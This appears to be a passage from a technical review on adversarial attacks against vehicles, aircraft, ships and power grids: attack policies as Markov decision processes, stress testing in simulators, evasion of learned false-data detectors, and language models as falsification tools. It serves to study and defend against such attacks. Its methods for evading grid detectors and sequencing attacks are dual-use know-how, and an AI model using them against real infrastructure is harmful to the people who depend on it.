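An attack on a perception model usually aims to cause one wrong output. To bring a whole vehicle or plant into an unsafe state, an attacker may need to cause several in the right order, and any attempt may fail. The attacker therefore needs a policy that specifies which attack to attempt in every state of the system. An attacker who knows how the system moves between states can compute this policy. Otherwise, a program can learn one by trial and error in a simulator, as safety testers have done since at least 2015.

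### A system described as a state machine

Choi and colleagues show how to compute the policy. Their state-machine car has six states: stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing and parking. In each state *s*, the attacker picks an action *a* that he wants the car to take and tries to fool the models behind that decision. He succeeds with probability *α*, which depends on the state and the action. If he fails, the car does whatever it would have done anyway. The chance that the car moves from *s* to another state *s*′ is therefore

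*T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *α* · [*a* leads to *s*′] + (1 − *α*) · *P*(*s*′ | *s*)

The square bracket equals 1 if the action leads to *s*′ and 0 if it doesn't. *P*(*s*′ | *s*) is the chance that the car would have moved to *s*′ without interference. Suppose a manipulation meant to make the car slow down works 30% of the time, and the car would have slowed down by itself 10% of the time. The total chance that the car slows down is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%.

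With a reward of 1 for the target state and a discount factor, this is a Markov decision process, and standard methods find the best policy exactly. The attacker doesn't have to solve it in two extreme cases. He only has to find an adversarial example if a single manipulation can produce the target state, or the shortest path through the state machine if every manipulation always succeeds.

The main finding is that the attacker's best action in one state depends on weaknesses in other states. Suppose the attacker wants the car to stand still, and the car can get there from lane keeping through either decelerating or parking. If the models used for decelerating are easier to fool than those used for parking, the attacker should push the car towards decelerating, even if lane keeping uses none of the sensors that those models depend on. (In the paper, the attacker favours the route with the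 smaller chance of success, which must be a slip.) The best policy also depends on the car's normal behaviour, such as whether it slows down for obstacles or drives around them.

### An example with four states

In an abstract system, we can calculate how much each defence helps. The system is normally in state N. The attacker can push it towards state A or state B, and either push succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the system in N. The attacker's next manipulation produces the bad state with probability 0.2 from A and 0.6 from B. If it fails, the system returns to N. The attacker receives a reward of 1 for reaching the bad state, and the discount factor is 0.9.

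If the attacker always chooses B, the values of the two states depend on each other:

- B = 0.9 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × N)
- N = 0.9 × (0.5 × B + 0.5 × N)

Solving the two equations gives about 0.77 for B and 0.63 for N. If he always chose A instead, N would be worth only 0.36, so B is the better choice.

| What the defender changes | Value of N to the attacker | Average steps to the bad state |
|---|---|---|
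| Nothing | 0.63 | 5 |
| Halves the weakness at N (0.5 to 0.25) | 0.50 | 8.3 |
| Halves the weakness at B (0.6 to 0.3) | 0.46 | 10 |
| Removes the weakness at B entirely | 0.36 | 15 |

Halving the weakness at B helps more than halving the one at N, even though every attack has to start at N. But once B is no weaker than A, the attacker switches to A, and further work on B changes nothing. At that point, halving the weakness at N would lower the value from 0.36 to 0.25.

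The attacker's choice at N also depends on what he believes about A and B. If he swapped their success rates, he would choose A and get 0.36 instead of 0.63.

### What the model leaves out

Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows these probabilities. The probabilities would be hard to obtain, since published success rates were poor predictors of which attacks worked on the four commercial cars described earlier. In the model, each manipulation also has a fixed chance of success, regardless of what the camera sees, and either produces the intended action or has no effect. In practice, it might produce a third, unintended action. Choi and colleagues list relaxing both simplifications as future work.

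They assume the attacker wants to succeed as soon as possible but has no deadline. With a deadline, the best action depends on the time left. Suppose the attacker in the example could also try to push the system directly from N to the bad state, with a 10% chance of success. With one step left, only the direct push can work. With two steps left, trying B first gives the attacker a 35% chance, compared with 19% for two direct pushes.

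The model also has no alarm, so a failed attempt only delays the attacker. This simplification matters more for defence. In the example he is certain to reach the bad state eventually, and hardening the components only makes him take longer. Suppose instead that operators notice one failed attempt in five and shut the system down safely. The value of N is then 0.48, nearly as low as after halving the weakness at B, and the chance that he ever succeeds falls from 100% to 68%. Any comparison of defences should therefore include noticing failed attempts, even if each attempt does no harm by itself.

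The paper reports no experiments on a real system. Its method needs an explicit state machine, and a driving model that turns camera images directly into steering doesn't have one. Choi and colleagues note that engineers know a good deal about hardening individual models, but they leave open how to redesign the state machine so that the system resists manipulation and still does its job.

### Learning the policy by trial

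When nobody knows the transition probabilities, a reinforcement-learning agent can estimate them, or estimate the value of each action directly. In the four-state example, an agent that had visited A and B 50 times each would typically have seen about 10 bad outcomes from A and 30 from B, and would prefer B. If the true rates of bad outcomes were 0.5 and 0.6, it would need to visit A and B several hundred times each to tell the rates apart reliably. That many visits are easy to run in a simulator, but on a real system every failed attempt might reveal the attacker.

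The agent also has to decide how often to retry actions that have looked poor so far. Monte Carlo tree search, a common method, builds a tree of the decisions it has tried. At each branch it picks the action with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *Q* is the action's average result so far, *N* is the number of visits to the branch, *n* is the number of times the search has tried the action, and *c* sets how much to explore. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has visited a branch 100 times. One action has an average of 0.5 after 90 tries and another has 0.4 after 10. Their scores are 0.73 and 1.08, so the search tries the second one again.

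### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses this kind of search to find the most likely way for a system to fail. An agent controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as the movements of other aircraft. It receives a large reward if the run ends in a failure, and otherwise a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to a failure. At each earlier step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the agent that collects the highest total has found the most likely failure.

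Suppose two runs end in a crash. In one, the agent chose three disturbances with probability 0.1 each, so the whole run has probability 0.001. In the other, the probabilities were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, which gives 0.0025. The agent prefers the second run, although it contains the least likely disturbance.

In Choi and colleagues' model, the attacker's manipulations may fail, whereas a disturbance chosen by the stress-testing agent always happens. The agent instead receives a larger penalty for rarer disturbances. That penalty makes sense only for events that happen by chance, so a tester looking for attacks has to remove it for whatever the attacker can alter.

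Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of a new collision-avoidance system for airliners, which the American aviation regulator supplied as compiled software. They couldn't read its internal state, so the agent controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator, which determine the "random" events that follow. Replaying the same seeds reproduces a run exactly, so the search could return to any earlier moment and try different seeds from there.

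A failure meant that two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Plain random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

These are not accident rates, because Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a near-collision. Many of the failures also required pilots to behave in ways they rarely do, such as first manoeuvring against the system's advice and then obeying it. The simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so it overstated how often sudden manoeuvres would occur. But the search found a rare problem in coordinating three aircraft, which the developers already knew about and were addressing.

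A variant compares two systems by running both on the same seeds and rewarding the agent when only one fails. The team searched 2,700 starting situations in each direction and found 28 runs in which only the new system failed and 39 in which only its predecessor failed. Engineers can use the same comparison to check whether an update has introduced a weakness.

### A policy that has to be retrained

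A tree search starts over for each situation. A neural network can learn one policy for many situations, which is closer to what Choi and colleagues call an attack policy. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that this kind of learning discovered more probable failures than tree search did, with less effort.

In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), the agent steers two simulated ships towards a third one that has a collision-avoidance system. The agent can change each ship's route up to five times per run, and its reward discourages abrupt turns. It receives only part of the simulator's state, so its network has a memory of earlier observations.

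Over five training runs, the policy with memory caused a collision in an average of 66.8% of 100 traffic situations. The same algorithm without memory reached 65.2% and did better in three of the five runs, so the experiment doesn't show that memory helped much. A third algorithm reached 51.8%. Each training run took about five to eight days on 64 processor cores. The researchers tested the policies on the same 100 situations they used for training, so the scores don't show how the policies would do in new ones.

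The avoidance system was deliberately simple. It could respond to only one ship at a time and always turned to starboard. When the researchers made it turn to port instead, the collision rate of the trained policy fell from 68% to 19%. They then trained the policy further, for as long as before, on a random mixture of both versions, and the rate rose to 55%.

A change in the system's behaviour can therefore make an existing attack policy much less effective, but only until somebody retrains it. Retraining needs a simulator that contains the new version, which the manufacturer has and an outsider usually lacks. Changing the direction of the turn did not fix the underlying weakness, because the system could still respond to only one ship. Tests with the old policy alone would have suggested a large improvement, so a manufacturer should retrain the adversary before trusting an update.

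### Crashes that nobody could have avoided

An agent rewarded for collisions tends to find the easiest ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars approaching a crossing with two pedestrians. In all 25 failures that the standard method found, the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian walked up to it. Engineers learn nothing from these failures because the car had already behaved correctly.

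The team tried two remedies separately. The first gave the agent a larger reward for failures whose paths were further, on average, from those it had already found. With the same number of search steps, the agent again returned 25 failures. Pedestrians still caused 15 of them, but in four the car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car came too close to the first. Rewarding variety therefore uncovered real weaknesses but did not eliminate the useless cases.

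The second remedy counts a crash only if the car is partly at fault. It uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that calculates a minimum safe distance from speeds, reaction time and braking power, and defines how the car should respond when the distance is too short. In a test with one car and one pedestrian, the standard method mostly found crashes in which the car had behaved properly. With this remedy, the car had broken the rules at some point in every crash found, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, the car failed to stop for a pedestrian because of errors in its sensor readings, and an attacker who could alter those readings would look for the same failure.

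The verdict depends on the values used in the rule. In the crossing example, the leading car travels at 11.1 metres per second and the other follows 17 metres behind at 12.5. Under the paper's braking limits, the safe distance is about 2.4 metres if the second car reacts instantly, which Corso and colleagues assumed because their simulated car has no delay. If it needs one second to react, the safe distance is about 17.3 metres, so the cars are already too close when the simulation starts. Corso and colleagues warn that industrial users should choose these values with care.

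### Keeping a learned adversary realistic

Later work on adversarial agents, simulated road users that learn to cause trouble for the car under test, has met the same difficulty. These agents cause collisions easily, but the collisions are harder to interpret. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* describes an earlier testing framework in which a learned adversary exposed over 11,000 collision cases in learned driving controllers. The adversary drives the car in front, and its reward rises as the following car's time gap shrinks. A gap of half a second gives a reward of 2 and a tenth of a second gives 10, up to a limit of 100. The researchers tested controllers with the leading car limited to the speeds used in training, and also with a lower speed range in which the adversary can cause collisions more easily. Comparing the two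 helps to distinguish controllers that fail in familiar traffic from those that fail mainly outside it.

*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the method to attack the simulated traffic itself. Developers often train driving software among vehicles that follow fixed rules, and the learned adversary lowered the scores of all the rule-based drivers it faced. Software trained only among such drivers may have learned from poor examples.

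Limiting what an adversary may do can keep it plausible. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* builds basic rules of driving logic into the search. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) scores each scenario on realism as well as collisions, and penalises physically implausible movements and vehicles that violate the road map. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) leaves the other drivers' behaviour unchanged and searches for dangerous starting positions. That should avoid absurd driving, but the starting positions themselves may be implausible. Lee and colleagues found a near-collision in which they couldn't tell how the aircraft would have reached the positions where the simulation placed them.

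Another approach is to interfere rarely and correct for it afterwards. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, trained the surrounding vehicles to drive normally most of the time and to learn when to make an adversarial manoeuvre, and which one. They report that this greatly reduces the number of test miles and still gives an unbiased estimate of the car's safety. This kind of correction is called importance sampling. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one of 10,000 real encounters, and the simulator makes it happen in one of ten. The tester then counts each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 simulated encounters contain 100 cut-ins and 20 crashes, the estimated rate is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or two crashes per 100,000 encounters. Ordinary simulation would need 50,000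 encounters on average to produce one crash. The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimate of how often cut-ins really happen.

Most driving data contains nothing worth learning from. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, a team there trained the surrounding vehicles only on the dangerous moments in the data, such as another driver running a red light. As a result, test vehicles met rare events in much less time.

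Unrealistic scenarios also do harm when developers use them for training. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) cites evidence that a driving agent trained on situations with no way out completes fewer trips and drives less efficiently in normal traffic, and it argues for scenarios that are hard but solvable. Running several drivers through the same scenario is a rough check of whether it is solvable. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* tests its scenarios on a simple car-following rule, a learned driver and a cautious rule-based expert. If the expert avoids the crash and the learned driver doesn't, the scenario is solvable and the learned driver has something to learn from it. If all of them crash, the scenario may be impossible, or it may have exposed a weakness that they share.

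## What has been shown against learned components in the power grid?

Most attacks on learned components in power grids have targeted models that forecast demand or prices and models that detect false meter readings. These attacks have caused large errors in both, nearly always in simulation. There is much less evidence on attacks against controllers trained by reinforcement learning and against language-model assistants. The harm from any of these attacks depends on how the rest of the grid responds to the wrong output, and spare generation, automatic protection and human staff keep many errors from causing harm.

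### Wrong forecasts of demand

Large power stations can take hours to start, so operators decide a day ahead which ones to run. They rely on a load forecast, which a model computes from past demand, the calendar and the expected weather. Attack studies usually assume that the attacker alters only the weather data. These inputs are less tightly constrained than meter readings, which have to agree with one another, because a temperature forecast of 14 degrees instead of 12 is physically possible. Researchers therefore set their own limit on how much the attacker may change each value.

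*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) used Swiss demand data and three types of neural network. Without interference, the forecasts were wrong by 1.5% to 1.7% on average. When the researchers changed the temperature inputs by up to 4 degrees Fahrenheit, the error rose to between 9% and 13%. They then simulated ten weeks of operation with forecasts that were too low. In the simulation, the operator had to cut off some customers on 19 or 22 of the 70 days, depending on the method of attack.

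Those figures come from a very simple simulated grid with one load, seven generators and no power lines. The generators could supply 11,900 megawatts and demand normally stayed below about 9,500, so the shortages arose because the operator had decided the day before to leave some generators off. The simulation gave the operator no chance to notice the error and start another generator. It also kept only 3% of forecast demand in reserve, while the altered temperatures could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts.

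Both methods also assumed that the attacker had generous access. In one, the attacker couldn't see the forecasting model but trained a surrogate on exactly the data the operator had used. The researchers acknowledge that less data, or different data, could weaken the attack. In the other method, the attacker could query the operator's model directly.

An attack's average harm can also hide how much the harm varies from hour to hour. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (2022) simulated attacks on load forecasts using Texas market data. A 5% attack raised the cost of generation over a quarter by about 17%, or 200 million dollars. But a 3% attack, examined hour by hour, had almost no effect in most hours and lowered the cost in some. A defender who tested a forecaster on a few ordinary days could easily miss the problem.

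Weather models are also becoming learned components. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) shows that altered observations can change generative diffusion models' predictions of extreme weather with little effect on the statistical properties of the input. Earlier work on wind and solar forecasts assumed that the attacker could alter the forecast itself or the record of past generation. Corrupted observations are a more plausible starting point, but the study doesn't examine how the resulting errors would affect a power grid.

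### When the larger error does less harm

Forecasting error is a poor measure of damage even when nobody corrects the error. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, studied factories that save money by running when electricity is cheap. They trained a price forecaster on German market data, altered its inputs, and calculated what a simulated factory would pay under the true prices of November 2024. One attack was designed to make the forecast as wrong as possible, and the other to make expensive hours look cheap. The first produced two to three times as much forecasting error as the second but cost the factory much less.

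For example, suppose a factory has to run in two of three hours, and the true prices are 50, 60 and 100. A forecast of 10, 20 and 60 is wrong by 40 in every hour, but the factory still picks the two cheapest hours and loses nothing. A forecast of 50, 85 and 80 is wrong by at most 25, but the factory runs in the first and third hours and pays 150 instead of 110. The schedule depends on how the forecast prices compare with one another, and a large error can leave that unchanged.

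When the changes were too small for a person to notice, the factory kept about 90% of its savings. Without an attack, the most flexible factory in the main comparison saved 8.3% of its electricity cost, so the loss was roughly 0.8% of the bill. Much larger changes eliminated the most flexible factories' savings.

The attacker in this study knew the forecasting model completely, so the results lean towards the worst case for that model. But Kortmann and Cramer judged what a person would notice by looking at the altered curves, and didn't test this on anyone. Their main cost figures also come from a single month, although they discuss seasonal effects separately. They removed physically impossible values, such as solar generation at night or negative demand, because these would give the attack away. Defenders can check incoming data for the same kinds of values. In some cases, removing the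 negative values took out much of what the first attack had changed.

### What absorbs a wrong forecast

A grid operator has more ways than a factory to recover from a bad forecast. One is the reserve, generating capacity that can respond at short notice. Suppose the operator expects a demand of 9,000 megawatts and holds 3% in reserve, or 270 megawatts. A forecast that is 200 megawatts too low only requires extra fuel. If it is 1,000 megawatts too low, the reserve isn't enough, but demand climbs over several hours. Staff can see demand exceeding the forecast during the morning and start more generators, buy power from neighbouring grids or ask large customers to use less.

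Operators also commonly run a grid so that it survives the sudden loss of any single major component, a practice called the N-1 rule. A grid that can suddenly lose a 1,000-megawatt power station can usually cope with a forecast error of the same size that builds up slowly. But covering an outage and covering a forecast error draw on the same spare capacity. If a false forecast has used up the reserve, a breakdown in the same hour could do damage that neither would have done alone. A study that simulates only the false forecast will miss this case.

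Protection relays measure current and voltage locally and disconnect equipment that exceeds its limits. They work without the control room's forecast, so a false forecast doesn't disable them. They protect equipment but not necessarily the customers' supply, because when a relay disconnects an overloaded line, the power shifts to other lines and may overload those too.

Experienced staff may distrust a forecast that doesn't fit the season, or phone a colleague on site. Such checks help least when the false data appear on every screen the staff would use to verify the forecast.

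These protections are weakest just after a blackout, when few generators are running. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulated this situation on a modified version of a public test network with 123 connection points. The operator divided the network into four microgrids, sections that can run on their own generation, and reconnected customers in stages according to a load forecast. The researchers altered the forecast's weather inputs, made a restoration plan from the resulting forecast, and checked whether the plan would work with the true loads.

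One microgrid restored all its customers. In the other three, the plan failed at some stage and left about 1%, 22% and 81% of the load without power. Available capacity explains much of the difference. In the worst-hit microgrid, a mismatch of 21 kilowatts caused no trouble in the first stage. In the second stage, the generators could change their output only slowly, and the plan failed when the load was 2,844 kilowatts instead of the expected 2,822.

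That gap is less than 1%, which is smaller than the Swiss forecasters' average error without an attack. Chao and colleagues assume that the forecast is accurate unless attacked, but an ordinary forecasting error could presumably break such a plan too. Their results are therefore as much evidence of too little margin in the plan as of vulnerability to attack. The simulation also counts a stage as failed when no solution satisfies all the constraints with most of the generators fixed at their planned output, whereas a crew on site might instead connect fewer streets at a time. Chao and colleagues propose keeping more of the flexible generation free in the early stages, which would help against both attacks and ordinary forecasting errors.

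### Evading a learned detector

False readings that agree with one another pass the residual test, as an earlier section explained, so researchers have trained models to recognise them from other signs. These detectors learn what the grid normally looks like, or learn from labelled examples of attacks. The attacker's readings must then pass both the residual test and the learned detector, and still cause the error he wanted.

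In the earlier example, three meters should all read about 10, and an attacker who shifts them all to about 12 passes the residual test. Suppose a learned detector has seen readings only between 9 and 11 at this time of day. It will flag 12, so the attacker has to settle for 11. The attack is still possible, but the detector has cut the error he can cause without an alarm from 2 to 1.

This is why attack methods from image recognition transfer badly to the power grid. According to *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), changes that work very well against image classifiers may not work against grid detectors.

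Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, studied attackers who know the detector completely and can meet all the conditions. The team trained several different detectors and let them vote. Readings that fooled one detector often failed to fool the others, and together the detectors correctly classified up to 94.2% of cases. Accuracy rose above 99% when the simulated operator also changed the electrical properties of some power lines from time to time, which made the attacker's knowledge of the grid out of date. These changes make the grid slightly more expensive to run.

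The test grids had 14, 30 and 118 connection points and a full set of meters, and all the data came from a simulator. The detectors looked at each set of readings separately. A control room receives readings in sequence, which would make the attacker's task harder because a sudden jump may stand out even if each set looks normal.

Other researchers have trained neural networks to produce false readings from historical data, without a model of the grid. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that attacks generated directly by earlier networks did not necessarily get past even the conventional check. The same paper proposes detecting learned attacks by their lack of noise. Real meters always have small errors, so readings that fit the physics too well for too long are suspicious.

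The broadest recent comparison is by Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*. They tested eight kinds of attack against ten learned detectors and the conventional checks on a 300-bus network, with attackers who controlled 10%, 30%, 60% or all of the sensors. Most of the attacks either evaded the detectors and changed little, or changed a lot and triggered alarms. Their own method scored 18.7% on a combined measure of stealth and impact, against 5.6% for the strongest competitor. Averaged over the four levels of access, it evaded the learned detectors 84% of the time and distorted the control centre's estimate of where demand was by about 22%. It passed the residual test 83% of the time.

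The 83% success rate is per snapshot, so it overstates an attacker's chance of sustaining the distortion, just as the miss rate per picture did for stop signs. If each hour's readings had an independent 83% chance of passing, the chance of passing ten hours in a row would be about 16%. The real chance would be higher if successes cluster, as they probably do, and an isolated alarm may not make anyone act.

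The average also includes the case where the attacker controls every sensor, which Islam and colleagues consider unrealistic. They count twelve earlier studies that assume a meter at every bus. Their measure of harm covers the control centre's view of demand, but not any decisions to dispatch generators or switch lines based on that view.

### Controllers that learn by trial

Several of the grid controllers that Zhang and colleagues list are trained by reinforcement learning. Attack researchers seem to have studied these controllers less than forecasters and detectors, even though a controller's wrong output acts on the grid directly.

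Such a study would have to measure how long the true voltage stays outside its permitted range and what the equipment's own limits do about it. Suppose a controller adjusts the voltage until the meter shows the target, and somebody makes the meter read 3% low. The true voltage then settles 3% above the target. If the permitted range is 5% on either side, the grid is still safe, but the attack would be counted as a complete success if the study counted wrong actions, because every action since the change was a mistake.

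Topology controllers change how the lines connect, usually to relieve an overload. An operator can simulate each proposed switch and refuse any that would break the N-1 rule. To defeat this check, false data would have to cause the controller to propose a harmful switch and the simulation to pass it. That is difficult if the two use separate data, but if both start from the same state estimate, a single false estimate can cause both errors, and the check adds much less protection than it appears to.

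The nearest experimental evidence comes from Khazraei and colleagues, who attacked a simulated pendulum, car and drone rather than a grid. A large grid is slower and has many more meters and independent protections, so the result can't be assumed to carry over. A small microgrid with little spare capacity looks like a closer comparison.

### Language models that advise operators

A language-model assistant takes logs, manuals and questions as input and answers in text. Physical laws barely constrain this input, because a false sentence in a maintenance report doesn't have to satisfy equations linking it to the sentences around it. The physical check has to come afterwards, when somebody compares the answer with the grid.

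Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, show how much such checking matters even without an attacker. They compared language models working alone with models that had to pass each calculation to trusted software and verify the result. When scheduling electric-car charging, the model on its own left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered as the one with checks. In another test, an assistant with access to a grid simulator repaired 17 of 39 cases in which a failed component would push the network beyond its limits, and reduced the total number of violations by about half. Wrong answers are as fluent as right ones, so an operator can't judge an answer without running the software again.

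*Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program can run correctly and still solve a different problem from the one the engineer meant. An assistant might also apply a rule from another region or an outdated version of a standard. The solver would not detect either mistake, because the arithmetic would be correct. An attacker who could plant a false document would presumably try to cause the same kind of mistake.

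Neither paper tests an attack, so we don't know from them how often planted text would change an operator's decision. Meng and colleagues, at the research institute of the grid company China Southern, write that these agents should not make grid-operating decisions on their own. CISA and its Australian counterpart give similar guidance on safety decisions in operational technology.

### What control rooms use today

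There is little published evidence about deployment, and many papers do not clearly distinguish tools that have been built from tools that operators rely on.

| Component | Evidence of use | What the attack studies show |
|---|---|---|
| Load and renewable forecasters | Operators plan against forecasts, and companies sell forecasting as a service | Large errors; simulated costs and outages that depend on missing corrections |
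| Fast security assessment | A European toolbox, and validation on an American utility's system | Physical constraints and data checks make it harder to fool |
| Learned attack detectors | Mostly experiments on public test grids | High evasion by well-informed attackers, with little evidence of physical harm |
| Reinforcement-learning controllers | Research, and the stated aims of at least one operator | Very little on whole grids |
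| Language-model assistants | Prototypes and research tools | Errors without an attacker; no measured effect of an attack on a grid |

Zhang and colleagues give three named examples. The iTesla project developed its security-assessment toolbox, researchers validated a similar method with the Entergy system in New Orleans, and the French transmission operator RTE "aims" to use machine learning to run its network. The first two support human decisions, and the third is a plan. Xie writes in *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems* that reinforcement-learning agents now regulate frequency and voltage in real time, but doesn't name an operator in that sentence. Utilities have little reason to publish details of their control software, so such controllers may be in use without public evidence.

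Xie's criticism of the research itself is easier to confirm. Many studies still judge a model by its accuracy or its cost savings and don't translate its errors into effects on voltage, frequency, reserves or the time needed to restore power. Chao and colleagues did this for one small network, and the results differed from one microgrid to the next. To learn its own exposure, a utility would have to repeat the analysis on its own grid, with its actual reserves and with its staff in the simulation.

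## What do language models and AI agents add to the search?

Earlier sections covered language models as parts of the system under attack, in driving models and operator assistants, but they can also search for attacks. A numerical search tool starts with no information about the system beyond the permitted range of each input. A language model's training text includes a lot about cars, pumps and power grids, so its first guess can already be good. Researchers have tried to use this by letting a model choose inputs for a simulator and by letting it plan or carry out the steps of an attack on an industrial network.

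### A model proposes and a simulator scores

LLM-Falsifier, the tool built by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, works in a loop:

1. A program reads the names and ranges of the inputs from the simulator's files, and takes the names of the relevant outputs from the requirement.
2. The language model receives this information and replies with one candidate input. For the car with the automatic transmission, that means a list of ten pedal values.
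3. The simulator runs the candidate, and separate software computes the robustness value.
4. If the value is negative, the search ends with a counterexample. Otherwise the program adds the candidate, its value and a few measurements from the run to the information for the next round.

LLM-Falsifier gives its language model the ten latest attempts and doesn't retrain it on the system. The model doesn't judge its own success, so a fluent but wrong idea wastes one simulation but cannot produce a false counterexample. An earlier method, optimisation by prompting, had a language model generate several candidates at once and kept only those with the best scores. LLM-Falsifier generates one at a time because every candidate requires a simulation.

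The measurements from each run include the outputs at a few moments and the critical time, the moment that determined the robustness value. In the near miss described earlier, the speed peaked at 119.6 at second 20, so the program reports that the robustness value of 0.4 came from the speed at that moment. For the Chasing Cars requirement, which is nested, the program finds the 30-second stretch whose widest gap was smallest, then reports when that gap occurred, because the next input has to reduce it.

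### What the names are worth

The team compared four versions of the tool to measure the effect of each kind of information. The first gave the model only numbered inputs and their scores, and each later version added more information. They used GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, with ten runs per requirement and at most 100 simulations per run. The table gives the number of successful runs and the average number of simulations in those runs.

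| Requirement | Numbers only | Plus names and the requirement | Plus output values | Plus the critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 120 for 20 s | 9 runs, 25.2 | 10 runs, 1.4 | 10 runs, 1.4 | 10 runs, 1.2 |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 for 30 s, speed below 35 for the first 4 s | 7 runs, 42.6 | 9 runs, 33.9 | 10 runs, 15.3 | 10 runs, 9.7 |
| Chasing Cars, gap requirement CC5 | 10 runs, 12.0 | 5 runs, 59.0 | 4 runs, 49.5 | 7 runs, 29.0 |
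| Neural controller of a magnet, requirement NNx | 10 runs, 1.0 | 10 runs, 1.0 | 10 runs, 1.0 | 10 runs, 1.0 |
| Stay in first gear for 2.5 s after entering it | 0 runs | 0 runs | 0 runs | 0 runs |

For the speed limit, nearly all the improvement came from the input names. Given inputs called throttle and brake, the model can guess that full throttle and no braking will make the car go fastest. Violating the second requirement means making the car go fast early while the engine stays slow, and the model can't tell from the names how much throttle is too much. For that requirement, the output values and the critical time cut the average from about 34 simulations to 10.

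More information didn't always help. On CC5, the model succeeded in every run when given only numbers, but in half the runs when also given the names and the requirement. Perhaps the names suggested a plausible but wrong strategy, and the model kept to it.

Physical knowledge can't explain the magnet result. The language model broke NNx with its first proposal, even without any names, while random search failed in all ten of its runs of up to 1,500 simulations each. The most likely explanation is that language models tend to propose round or extreme numbers, which uniform random sampling almost never produces, and that this controller fails on one of them. Something similar may explain part of the success on the speed limit. A tester who held each pedal either fully pressed or fully released would have only four combinations to try, and one of them breaks the limit. Random search is therefore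 a weak baseline here, and a fairer one would try simple extreme values first.

The model's training text may also have included discussions of how to break the transmission benchmark's requirements, since the benchmark has been public for about a decade. The paper doesn't list this possibility among its limitations. The comparison can't settle the question, because removing the names also removes the clue a model would use to recognise the benchmark. An unpublished simulator would give a cleaner test.

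### Fourteen first places and some telling failures

For the main comparison, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran LLM-Falsifier with the somewhat larger GPT-5 mini and compared its results with those of the 2025 contest tools on 21 requirements. By the ranking rule used in the earlier contest table, LLM-Falsifier came first on 14, including two ties. On six of them, its first simulation produced a counterexample in every run. FReaK, the strongest contest tool, always uses a random input for its first simulation because it needs data to build its surrogate.

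On one Chasing Cars requirement, LLM-Falsifier needed 9 simulations and FReaK needed 110. The difference was much smaller on the hardest engine-and-speed requirements, where LLM-Falsifier needed about 5 and FReaK about 6.

It broke CC4, the hardest Chasing Cars requirement, in only five runs. It never broke the first-gear requirement or a similar one about another gear, which both have the plateaus described earlier. FReaK broke both in every run, with fewer than ten simulations on average.

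The other failures were on neural controllers. With the magnet's tolerance at 3%, LLM-Falsifier found a violation in one of ten runs, after 97 simulations. Random search did better, finding one in every run after about 39 simulations on average. LLM-Falsifier found no violations with the tolerance at 4% or on the steam condenser. Of the four requirements that involve neural controllers, it reliably found violations of only NNx.

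The link between a throttle and a car's speed is common knowledge, but how a particular network reacts to a request depends on its training, and no text describes it. This gap is serious for testers of systems with learned components, because the trained part is often the one in doubt. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues likewise found their method weakest where the names give little indication of cause and effect. They suggest a hybrid in which the language model explores broadly and a numerical optimiser refines its best guesses.

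### What each guess costs

LLM-Falsifier stopped after 100 simulations to save money, while the other tools could use 1,500, so its failures are less conclusive. Random search broke the first-gear requirement in only one run, after 923 simulations, and a limit of 100 would have missed that success too. The limit can't have inflated LLM-Falsifier's 14 first-place results, because the tool succeeded in all ten runs on each.

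The evaluation cost around $100 in fees, far more than ordinary search tools cost to run. GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds per round on the transmission benchmark. On the engine-and-speed requirement in the table, it needed 3.3 simulations on average, compared with 7.4 for FReaK. The method suits slow simulators, because needing fewer simulations saves about four hours if each one takes an hour. If each takes a second, the language model runs for four and a half minutes to save four seconds of simulation, although FReaK also needs time for its own calculations.

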